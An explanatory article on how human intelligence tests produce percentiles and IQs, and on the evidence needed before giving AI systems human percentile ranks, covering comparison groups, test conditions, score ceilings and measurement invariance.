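# Human intelligence percentiles as a measure of AI, and the separate measurement of persuasion

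## How human intelligence tests produce percentiles

Intelligence tests rank people by how well they do on mental tasks, and psychologists report the rank as a percentile or an IQ. People now describe AI systems in the same terms. By May 2026 a new website was placing AI models on the human IQ scale, and VentureBeat reported in *AI IQ is here* that the site's charts showed a rise of roughly 60 points in 30 months. What people learn from hearing that an AI system is "smarter than 99% of people" depends first on what that phrase means when it describes a person.

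### From answers to an IQ

An IQ test consists of items such as words to define, patterns to complete and digits to put in order. The test taker earns points for correct answers, and the total is the raw score. A raw score means little alone, since 31 points on a block puzzle could be an excellent result or a poor one. To interpret raw scores, the publisher first gives the same items to a norm group, a sample meant to represent a stated population, and then compares every later test taker with that group.

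The WAIS-5 (Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, fifth edition), released in August 2024, is the current adult test in the most widely used family of IQ tests. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes its norm group of 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each older band. The group closely matches the US census in sex, ethnicity, education and region. The overall IQ comes from seven of the test's 20 subtests. These seven cover vocabulary, finding what two words have in common, copying patterns with blocks, completing visual patterns, balancing scales, ordering digits and copying symbols at speed. *WAIS-5 “By the numbers”* (2025), from the publisher Pearson, allows 45 minutes for them.

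Turning a raw score into a percentile is a matter of counting. The percentile is the share of the norm group that scored below the test taker, and where several people tie, the usual convention counts half of them as below. Oosterhuis, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2017), in *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals of Norm Statistics*, write this as

PR = 100 × [P(X < x) + ½ P(X = x)],

where PR is the percentile rank, x is the score in question and P is a proportion of the norm group. A set of university course notes, *Norms and Standardized Scores*, has a small worked case with 52 test takers. Of these, 28 scored below 30 and 7 scored exactly 30, so a score of 30 sits at (28 + 3.5) / 52, or about the 61st percentile.

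The IQ is the same information on another scale. Voncken, Albers and Timmerman (2018), in *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores*, give the conversion. One looks up the percentile on the normal distribution (the bell curve) to find z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and then computes

IQ = 100 + 15z.

The average of 100, the standard deviation of 15 and the bell shape are all conventions. With this conversion, test makers fit the IQs in the norm group to a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the raw scores.

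Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2024) shows how raw scores become a percentile for a sample examinee, a 70-year-old woman. Her raw score on each subtest is converted to a scaled score, on which 10 is average for her age. Her seven scaled scores add up to 82, which corresponds to an IQ of 111 and the 77th percentile. On the block puzzle, she earned 31 raw points, which gives her a scaled score of 11, slightly above average. Compared with people aged 20 to 34, the same 31 points would give her a scaled score of 8, or about the 25th percentile.

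A test with old norms gives scores that are too high, because Americans gained about three IQ points per decade on the same items over most of the past century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. At that rate, the previous edition of the WAIS, with norms from 2007–2008, now overstates IQs by about five points. But Winter and colleagues estimated a gain of only 1.2 points per decade from 186 people who had taken both the previous and current editions, so the size of the correction is somewhat uncertain.

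The highest-scoring age group also differs between abilities. In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) scored every adult age group against the norms for ages 25 to 34. After they adjusted for education, overall IQ was highest at ages 20 to 24 and verbal comprehension at 45 to 54. The phrase "smarter than 99% of people" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people, their ages and when they were tested.

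### Rank and amount

A percentile records the order of scores but not the distances between them. In the middle of the range, where many students in the class of 52 had similar scores, one more raw point moved a student from the 49th percentile to the 61st. Near the top, one more point moved a student only from the 94th to the 98th. For this reason, according to the course notes, averaging percentile ranks is not meaningful.

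IQ points are also calculated from ranks, although they look more like an amount than percentiles do. Going from 100 to 110 takes a person from the 50th percentile to the 75th, while going from 130 to 140 takes them only from 97.7 to 99.6. The two steps are the same distance on the bell curve, but they don't necessarily add the same amount of reasoning ability, because the spacing between scores is based on ranks. The scale also has no true zero, so an IQ of 140 does not mean 40% more reasoning ability than an IQ of 100.

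Percentile ranks also have a maximum, so a test taker who outscores everyone in the norm group gets the top rank whether the margin is one item or a hundred.

### How far up the scale the data go

The bell curve gives a rarity for every IQ, however high. The table lists these rarities and the average number of people that rare expected in a norm group the size of the WAIS-5's, both in the whole sample and in a single age band.

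| IQ | z | Percentile | Rarity (this IQ or higher) | Expected among 2,020 | Expected among 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 1 in 2 | 1,010 | 90 |
| 115 | 1 | 84.1 | 1 in 6 | 320 | 29 |
| 130 | 2 | 97.7 | 1 in 44 | 46 | 4 |
| 145 | 3 | 99.87 | 1 in 741 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 160 | 4 | 99.997 | 1 in about 31,000 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

About 20 people in the full sample score above the 99th percentile, an IQ of about 135. That is a small number but usable, since sampling error means the true percentile could be anywhere from roughly 98.6 to 99.4. Two or three people score above 145, and another sample of the same size could easily contain none or five. The chance that the sample includes anyone above 160 is about one in sixteen. Oosterhuis and colleagues note that a norm sample can be large enough to estimate the average precisely but still too small to estimate extreme percentiles.

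Larger samples exist, but they are still far too small to include many people with very high IQs. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* uses the norm groups of two editions of another American battery, the Woodcock–Johnson, with 8,782 and 7,416 people aged from 2 to over 90. A sample of either size would contain, on average, about 0.25 people with an IQ of 160 or higher. A norm group would need more than 300,000 people to contain ten of them on average.

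Test makers can fit a smooth curve across ages, so that the estimates for each age band also use data from neighbouring bands. Voncken and colleagues work with models of this kind and note that the tails of the score distribution remain difficult to estimate. Percentiles for scores more extreme than any in the sample come only from the fitted curve.

Some writers calculate an IQ without a norm group. *What AI scores while we can still keep score*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the share of Americans who achieve a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, about 1 in 8 million, and applies the formula in reverse to get a "Math-IQ" of 177. It then assigns that value to the AI systems that scored full marks in July 2026. The arithmetic is right, but the United States sends six contestants a year, so nearly all of the 8 million never attempted the problems. The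 177 is therefore the rarity of an achievement converted into IQ units, which make it look like a measurement.

### The general factor

Forty-five minutes of testing cannot sample every mental ability, but psychologists draw broad conclusions from it because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. Charles Spearman first noticed this pattern, called the positive manifold, in children's school grades. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* reports that later researchers have found it across many cultures and populations. The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that captures most of what the scores have in common.

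*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports how strongly four tests from a very large British health study relate to each other and to the general factor, g. Any two of the tests correlated at between 0.30 and 0.41, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Each test also has a loading, which is its correlation with g. The loadings were 0.55 for completing visual patterns, 0.63 for matching symbols to digits, 0.53 for verbal and numerical reasoning, and 0.79 for a timed trail-drawing task (ignoring the minus sign, which is there because a high score on that task is bad). The average of the squared loadings is 0.40. In that sense, g accounts for 40% of the differences in scores, and the other 60% comes from the particular tests and from error.

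A score on one narrow test only weakly predicts a score on another. Multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation that the general factor alone would produce between them. For the visual patterns and the symbol matching, this is 0.55 × 0.63, or about 0.34. If a person scores at the 97.7th percentile on the patterns, two standard deviations above average, the best guess for their symbol matching is 2 × 0.34, or about 0.7 standard deviations above average. That is only the 75th percentile, and many individuals will land far from it.

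A varied battery does much better, because the peculiarities of the separate tests partly cancel out. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* cites correlations above 0.98 between general factors from different sets of tests, and the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* concludes that the choice of battery makes little difference to how people rank. According to *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, the general factor, g, is among the best predictors of performance at school and work, and the tests with the highest loadings on g generally predict best.

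The cause of the correlations is still unknown. Spearman's idea led some psychologists to treat g as a single innate cause of performance, but others dispute both that interpretation and the value of one overall score. An overall score can hide differences between abilities. Pearson's sample examinee has an IQ of 111, but she scored at the 95th percentile in verbal comprehension and the 42nd in working memory.

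Not knowing what causes the correlations does little harm to predictions about people, because the correlations have been found repeatedly. It matters more for a new kind of test taker, because without a known cause nobody can argue that the same correlations must hold. The general factor describes how members of a population differ from one another, so it has to be calculated separately for a population of AI models. Even among people, an IQ can be used to predict another ability only if the correlation between them has been measured. For example, none of the seven WAIS-5 subtests involves changing another person's mind, so an IQ indicates persuasive ability only if the two turn out to be correlated.

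### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same person the same score. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, X = T + E, and a reliability of 1 would mean no error. The WAIS-5 comes close, with an average reliability of 0.97 for the overall IQ, according to the 2024 paper by Winter and colleagues. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.93 between the first and second results of 201 people who took the test twice, about a month apart. Even so, Pearson prints a 95% interval of 106 to 116 around the sample examinee's IQ of 111, which is about the 66th to the 86th percentile.

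The norms also contain error, which publishers often leave out of their intervals. Oosterhuis and colleagues give the example of a five-year-old boy, Oliver, who scores 56 on a test of social skills. Under the manual's rules, a score below 59, the 5th percentile, counts as a significant deficit. The interval that allows for measurement error in Oliver's score runs from 53.2 to 58.8, entirely below that cutoff. But the cutoff is also an estimate, based on a sample of children, and once the researchers allow for its error too, they cannot tell whether his deficit is significant or only moderate.

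A test can give consistent scores without measuring what its users think it measures, which is a problem of validity. The main American reference on validity is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Its 2014 chapter on *Validity* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. By this definition, the phrase "the validity of the test" is a mistake, because validity applies to each interpretation and use of the scores. For example, evidence that a mathematics test places students in suitable courses does not show that the same scores can be used to evaluate their teachers.

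The evidence has to connect the score to the construct, the attribute the test is meant to measure. A test may cover too little of the construct, as when a reading test leaves out a common kind of text. It may also measure something outside the construct, as when long English sentences in a mathematics problem hold back students who are still learning English. How test takers reach their answers can matter too. If a test is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, the *Validity* chapter calls for finding out whether test takers reason about the material or follow a standard algorithm that works only for those items.

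None of this evidence automatically applies to new groups of test takers. In *The argument-based approach to validity*, Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) observe that people who ask for a "valid measure" often assume, without checking, that scores will mean the same thing in every group. They are writing about health questionnaires, but comparing IQs across populations requires the same assumption, which psychologists call measurement invariance and test for. The norms and reliability figures for the WAIS-5 all come from humans aged 16 to 90. Under the Standards, a user who interprets scores in a way the developer has not supported must supply evidence for that interpretation.

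## What it means to give an AI system a human percentile

An AI developer that reports a score at the 99th percentile has compared its system with a group of people on one test. Many listeners take away something larger, that the system is more capable than 99% of people. The step from the first statement to the second needs five premises:

1. The system took the test under conditions comparable to those the people had.
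2. The reference group is the relevant one for the conclusion.
3. The test measures the same construct in the system as in people.
4. The score predicts in the system what it predicts in people.
5. The scale still separates better from worse performance at that height.

The norms of a test like the WAIS-5 cover only people, so each premise needs its own evidence when an AI system takes the test. Premises 1, 2 and 5 depend on who took the test, how they took it and how hard it was, and published cases provide much of the evidence needed to settle them. Premises 3 and 4, discussed afterwards, need evidence about whether a human test measures the same ability in a machine and whether one score represents the machine's other abilities.

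### How percentiles came into AI

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on its language model GPT-4 compared the model's scores on school and professional exams with the distributions of human scores. The reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 had similar tables, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues describe in *Position* (2026).

Later in 2023, the Google DeepMind paper *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues) used percentiles to define "Levels of AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Level 1, Emerging, covers systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Level 2, Competent, starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3, Expert, at the 90th, and Level 4 at the 99th. The word "skilled" narrows the comparison group, which for English writing includes only adults who are literate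 and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level by meeting its threshold on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could still do badly at some of them. In September 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT Level 1 overall but Competent at short essays and simple code.

A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" and kept the percentiles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI agents, still lists the levels, including Level 5 for systems that outperform 100% of humans.

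Google DeepMind's newest version is closer to a testing procedure. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving a system and a large human sample the same tasks, then reporting the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. The reference group is now a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, rather than skilled adults. So far this is a plan, and the paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a lower bar, using "AGI" for a system at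 roughly the human median on most cognitive tasks.

Anthony (2020) used a percentile even earlier, in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The question lists four conditions that a single system must meet. One is a score at the 75th percentile of that year's students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, which was 600 points in 2016. The system must work from images of the exam pages and have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.

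In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick credited GPT-4 with meeting the SAT condition and said only the condition involving a classic Atari game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited a different model with each of the three conditions met so far, but the question requires one system to meet all four. The article also restates the 75th percentile as "75% SAT performance", although getting 75% of the questions right could correspond to almost any percentile. On Metaculus the question was still open in 2026, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027. If Mollick is right about the SAT, a model released in 2023 passed the percentile threshold years before most forecasters expect one system to meet all four conditions.

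Most newspaper readers see AI percentiles in the form of IQ scores. The website TrackingAI gives chatbots a public puzzle test from Mensa Norway and a second, unpublished set of questions. In 2025 OpenAI's model o3 scored 136 on the public test, which CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported as better than 98% of people. In July 2026 the newer GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished questions, and ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！* (2026) gave the figure as 99%. The standard conversion of 136 is 99.2%. By September, *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), put an AI system at 151, the maximum score on a Mensa test, above 99.97% of people.

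AI IQ, the site whose charts VentureBeat described in May 2026, instead bases its numbers on 12 AI benchmarks in four areas: abstract puzzles, mathematics, programming and academic questions. Its founder, the engineer Ryan Shea, converts each result to an IQ along a curve set by hand, then averages the four areas. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 136. No norm group took the 12 benchmarks, so this 136 is not a rank among people, even though the site plots it on a bell curve.

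### Choosing the comparison group

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in many American states, with a score in the top 10% of test takers. It scored 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the essays. GPT-4 is long out of date, but its result is still a useful example because Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, worked out where that score falls in several different groups of people.

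The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and most states release only pass rates, because a candidate's licence depends on passing, not rank. OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The most likely source Martínez could find was a footnote by the researchers who ran the simulated exam, which mentions a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

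Most people who take the exam in February, however, are trying again after failing in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeaters and 284 first-time candidates. The median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 in February and 282 in July. On the July chart, GPT-4's score falls to the 68th percentile.

Repeaters make up about 23% of July candidates too. No chart exists for first-timers alone, so Martínez assumed a bell curve with their average score, 287.6, and estimated its spread from the pass rate in New York. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35. GPT-4 is then (298 − 287.6) / 35, or 0.3, standard deviations above average, which is the 62nd percentile. For a comparison with qualified lawyers, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. About 31% of first-timers score below 270 and 62% score below 298. Among those who pass, the share below GPT-4 is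 therefore (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%. (His abstract has 48%, which is his figure for a score of 300.)

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The two lower rows depend on his assumptions about the shape and spread of the scores, but the largest single drop, from the 90th percentile to the 68th, comes directly from the Illinois charts.

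The right row depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Nobody needs a percentile to find out whether GPT-4 would pass, because its score of 298 is above the passing score of 270. The bottom row is the best of the four for judging whether it writes legal essays as well as a lawyer, but even that row describes people at the very start of their careers. The choice of row would also decide the model's grade on the Levels of AGI. A score of 298 puts GPT-4 on the edge of Expert among February candidates, at Competent among July candidates, and just short of Competent among those who passed. The same score would probably rank near the top of the sample that Burnell and colleagues propose, adults with a secondary education, because few of those adults have studied law.

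Many AI benchmarks have a weaker human comparison than the bar exam. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes researchers for often testing whichever people are easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. Researchers then often report only the group's average score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the paper gives scores of about 70% for experts in the relevant field and 85–88% for the best models. The average doesn't show how much the experts' scores varied, so a model at 88% may have beaten nearly all of them or only a modest majority.

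### What counts as the same conditions

Human candidates get fixed exam instructions, but the tester chooses the prompt for a language model, and Martínez measured how much that prompt affects the score. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions right with the bare request "Please answer the following question", and 79.5% with a detailed prompt that included sample questions and answers. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates. Human candidates also study sample questions, so the longer prompt is not obviously unfair. But the percentile depends on both the model and the prompt, so a reader needs to know both to interpret it.

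A percentile also depends on how the exam is marked. Official bar examiners train for the job, follow a detailed rubric, and first mark 30 essays blind to check that they agree. GPT-4's essays were marked by some of the researchers, who were trained lawyers but reported neither an official rubric nor training in bar exam marking. They compared the essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, though the marks those answers received are unknown, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. The multiple-choice result is much better supported, because Martínez repeated the test and GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, compared with 75.7% originally.

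An AI system may score higher on a test if its training data included the questions or answers, a problem machine-learning researchers call contamination. TrackingAI keeps its second question set unpublished for this reason. In 2025, o3 scored 136 on the public Mensa test and 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate. The first score is at the 99th percentile, reached by roughly one person in 120, and the second is at the 86th, reached by about one in seven. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from difficulty rather than contamination. And since GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished set in July 2026, exposure to the public test is a poor explanation for the newer high scores. Burnell and colleagues also want private test items, and they want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results, which is sensible because outsiders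 cannot inspect the questions.

Private items do not remove every difference in preparation. The Metaculus question limits the number of SAT exams in the training data but allows any amount of other mathematics practice, including far more than a student could complete. Martínez makes a related point about the bar exam, which people take without books. He argues that GPT-4 effectively takes it "open-book" because training has stored so much legal text in the model. Lawyers also rely on memorized legal text, which is a fair reply if the question is only who gets more answers right, but a less convincing one if the exam is supposed to show what candidates can do without looking things up.

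The number of attempts can change a result even more than the prompt. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If it gets five attempts and at least one must succeed, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If all five must succeed, its chance is 0.5⁵, or 3%. A person normally sits an exam once, so the fairest comparison is the model's average over several single attempts, which is how Martínez scored GPT-4.

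For some uses, it matters more whether a model answers correctly every time. A model that answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of answering it correctly a hundred times in a row. In December 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Humanity's First Exam, which scores models on whether they get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4%. An ordinary percentile from a single sitting doesn't measure this consistency.

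Tools are the hardest condition to match. Psychologists usually restrict them, because a calculator, for example, would defeat the purpose of a mental arithmetic test. AI companies increasingly sell systems with search, code execution and other tools built in, and often do not disclose how the parts fit together. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system and giving the human sample the same access to external tools. They admit the awkward consequence that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a computer. This seems acceptable for a claim about what a product can do, but not for a claim about reasoning ability, unless the people in the comparison had equivalent help and knew how to use it.

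### When the scale runs out

The human sample limits how high a percentile a test can establish. A system whose true rank in the population is the 97th percentile will still beat all 100 people in a random sample about once in 20 tries, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048. To rule out a true rank below the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, the system must beat everyone in a sample of about 300 people. Burnell and colleagues mention a stricter standard, in which a system must equal or beat the best person in the sample on every faculty, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They also warn that even a highly representative sample will probably miss part of the range of human ability.

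Tests also have a maximum score. The system that 网易 reported at 151 had reached it, so a much better system would have scored 151 too. The percentile attached to that score is an extrapolation, because an IQ of 151 corresponds to about one person in 3,000 and the whole WAIS-5 norm group has fewer than 3,000 people. Scores also bunch together near the top. In May 2026, two models from different companies tied at 145 on TrackingAI's Mensa test and a third scored 141, according to VentureBeat. The three may have been about equally good at the puzzles, or the test may have had too few hard ones to separate them.

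Romero and colleagues point out that a human baseline on one benchmark is of little use once a harder benchmark has replaced it. Researchers then have to recruit and test a new sample of people, and few people can take part when the material is hardest.

Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes how 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in 2026 to grade AI answers to ten problems from a project called First Proof. Across four AI systems, seven of the ten problems received a passing grade. This result is informative about what the systems can do, but it doesn't give them a human percentile.

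AI systems also proved theorems in 2026 that no person had proved. Every human score on such a problem is zero, so the system's percentile rank is 100 whether it proved a famous, long-standing conjecture or a minor lemma that nobody had tried to prove. Because the rank no longer depends on how good the work is, mathematicians comparing two systems at this level have to look at how hard the problems were, how many people had tried them and what the proofs contain.

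Definitions of advanced AI have the same limit. The Levels of AGI have a single step above the 99th percentile, for systems that outperform everyone, and percentiles can't divide that step further. *From AGI to ASI* uses the human median to define AGI but gives no percentile for superintelligence, which it describes as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. It predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, since current models are already superhuman in many respects. The system's percentile on those tasks would be 100 whether it was slightly or vastly better than the best person.

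### Where a human percentile is useful

Nearly everyone understands percentiles, whereas most AI benchmarks mean nothing to people outside the field. One commentator quoted by VentureBeat found progress much easier to follow on AI IQ's charts than in "another giant leaderboard table". Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, but even they grant that comparing models with people on those tests can offer valuable insights into what the models can do.

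Human percentiles are best used to judge whether a system could take over work that people do now. Romero and colleagues consider human comparison critical for this purpose, and for informing policy-makers and the public about risks. The Levels of AGI use skilled adults as the comparison group. This is the right group because an employer choosing between a translator and a translation system does not need to know how people who speak only one language would do.

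The argument also needs fewer premises when the task is defined. Suppose a company gives an AI system and its own claims handlers the same 500 insurance claims, with the same files and software. Assessors then rate the results without knowing who handled which claim. If the system does better than 90% of the handlers, the company can conclude that the system is better than most of its staff at such claims. The company doesn't have to know whether the system reasons as people do, because the conclusion is only about the task tested. The ceiling matters less too, since a replacement only has to be better than the people it would replace.

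An exam is usually a poor substitute for a trial of this kind. Martínez doubts that the bar exam is a good proxy for legal competence even in people, because its questions, especially the multiple-choice ones, do not resemble what practising lawyers do. Burnell and colleagues insist that anyone deploying a system should test it in the workflow where it will be used, and that speed counts as well as correctness. A software bug fix is worth more after one minute than after six hours, regardless of the system's percentile.

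The same caution applies to tests of changing people's minds, for which OpenAI has also published human percentiles. If the test is fair and the comparison group is relevant, a percentile supports a conclusion about that task. The claim that a system is "more capable than 99% of people" also requires evidence that the test measures the same ability in machines as in people, and that the ability extends to untested tasks.

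## Whether a human test measures the same ability in a machine

Equal scores indicate equal ability only if the test has measurement invariance, meaning that it works the same way for everyone who takes it. Psychologists routinely check for this across groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers of the test's language. Anyone who ranks an AI system among people assumes the test also works the same way for people and machines.

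### Intercepts and loadings

Psychologists state the condition with a factor model, an equation that relates each answer to an ability nobody can observe directly:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here X_i is the score on item i and ξ is the test taker's ability, in standard deviations from the average. The intercept α_i is the score expected from someone of average ability. The loading λ_i is how much the score rises with each standard deviation of ability, and ε_i is noise from everything else that affects the answer. In 1993 the psychologist William Meredith defined full invariance as F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ), which means that people of equal ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to.

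An invented test shows what goes wrong without it. The test has two parts, recalling digits and completing visual patterns, and in people both depend on one ability. The average person recalls 7 digits, plus 1.5 for each standard deviation of ability, and completes 10 patterns, plus 3 for each standard deviation. Digit recall is hard for people because they must hold the list in memory. A language model has the whole list in front of it as text, so it repeats all 16 digits of the longest list, however good or bad it is at patterns. On that part its intercept is 16 and its loading is 0. Leaving out the noise, the scores are:

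| Test taker | Digits | Patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person two standard deviations above average | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 26 |
| Language model that completes patterns as well as the average person | 16 | 10 | 26 |

The person's total of 26 is at the 97.7th percentile. The model gets the same total and the same percentile, although its pattern completion is only average. Real tests have this problem too, since ordering digits is one of the seven subtests used to calculate a WAIS-5 IQ.

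Full invariance is a demanding condition, and researchers also work with weaker forms that permit fewer comparisons.

| Form | What the two groups must share | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which ability | The overall structure of the test, but no scores |
| Metric | The above, plus equal loadings | Differences between members of the same group, and how ability relates to other things |
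| Scalar | The above, plus equal intercepts | The average ability of the two groups |
| Strict | The above, plus equally large noise | The spread and precision of raw scores as well |

Suppose the language model started from 16 digits but, like people, recalled 1.5 more for each standard deviation of ability. Its loadings would match the human ones, so the test would have metric invariance. A gap of 4.5 points between two such models would then mean the same as that gap between two people. But every model would still score nine points higher than a person of the same ability. A human percentile compares a model's score with people's scores, so it needs at least scalar invariance.

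Sometimes only a few items break the condition. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) quotes a 1979 definition under which an item is unbiased if people of the same ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. Nobody can observe ability directly, so analysts usually match test takers on their total score. This works when most of the items are sound. In the invented test, an analyst would match the person and the model at 26 and find that the digits favour the model by six points and the patterns favour the person by six. The analyst cannot tell from the scores alone which part is at fault, and has to know that the model was reading the digits rather than remembering them.

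### The argument for giving up human tests

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare testing a language model's intelligence or personality to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

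Their argument starts from how psychologists build a test. Psychologists begin with a theory of a trait, write items for a stated population, and test them on a sample from it. They use factor analysis to check that the items depend on the trait as the theory predicts, and revise the items until they do. They can use a score to describe a person or predict what that person will do only after this work, and only for people from that population.

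A language model comes from outside the population, which creates two separate problems. The test items may depend on the trait differently in the model, as digit recall did in the example. The trait itself may also not apply to the model, because psychologists derived it from differences among people, who have bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat the score as a measurement of the human trait before ruling out both problems.

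Human-looking scores are poor evidence that a model has a human trait. Personality questionnaires often mix statements that express a trait with reverse-keyed ones that express its opposite, and the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers. If half the items are reverse-keyed, a model that answers 4 to everything on a scale from 1 to 5 gets 4 on half the items and 6 − 4 = 2 on the other half. Its average is 3, even though it gave the same answer to statements and their opposites. That is an ordinary human score. In one reference sample, average human scores on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

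Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Big Five Inventory-2 100 times. This 60-item questionnaire measures five traits that many psychologists use to describe personality: open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers dropped 18 items that GPT-4 had answered identically every time, treated the 100 runs as a population, and estimated how strongly each remaining item loads on each trait. One of these items, a statement about being inventive, loads 0.60 on open-mindedness in a sample of 470 people and no more than 0.22 on any other trait. In GPT-4 it loaded 0.25 on open-mindedness, 0.24 on neuroticism and −0.21 on conscientiousness. Open-mindedness therefore explains 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in people's answers to this item and about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in GPT-4's.

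This demonstration is weaker than it looks because the five traits describe differences between people, while 100 runs of one model are more like one person filling in the questionnaire 100 times. There is no reason to expect the five traits to emerge from that. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, but add that earlier versions of the experiment, in which the model played different personas or began from a random first answer, did not show invariance either.

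Even a test that passed would need outside evidence. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a construct by its nomological network, the set of relations that theory predicts between the construct and other things. For example, people diagnosed with depression should score high on negative emotionality. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If those other benchmarks measure something else, the agreement counts against the claim. The scores could agree simply because they all depend on how much computing power went into training each model. Sühr and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims to measure "machine intelligence" to show strong correlations with things that accompany intelligence in people.

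They want researchers to develop tests for traits on which AI systems differ, rather than use human tests. They admit that basic questions are open, including whether to measure a model, a single run or a persona. A representative sample of models is also hard to define, since many of the roughly 4,500 models listed on one public leaderboard derived from a few originals. AI researchers have a large advantage over psychologists because they can alter a model's training data or prompt and see whether the score changes as the theory predicts, while psychologists cannot change a person's upbringing and repeat the test.

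The proposal would take a long time to carry out. Sühr and colleagues give working memory as an example of a well-established construct. Psychologists proposed it in 1974 and were still separating it from short-term memory in 1999. AI companies replace their models within months, so even if a test took only two years to validate, few people would still be using the models it was validated on.

### Personality and attitude questionnaires

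Most direct research on invariance between people and language models concerns personality and attitudes rather than intelligence. The results are mostly negative.

In an earlier study by the same group, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted", and their answers did not reproduce the five-factor structure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises results from three models on the Big Five Inventory-2, where this tendency to agree reached 1.5 points on the five-point scale. The human factor model fitted the answers very badly, even when Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of how well a test's items agree with each other, was acceptable. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the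 lens of latent variables*, compared people with three models on two other personality questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar constructs in the models, and that the models might not have those constructs.

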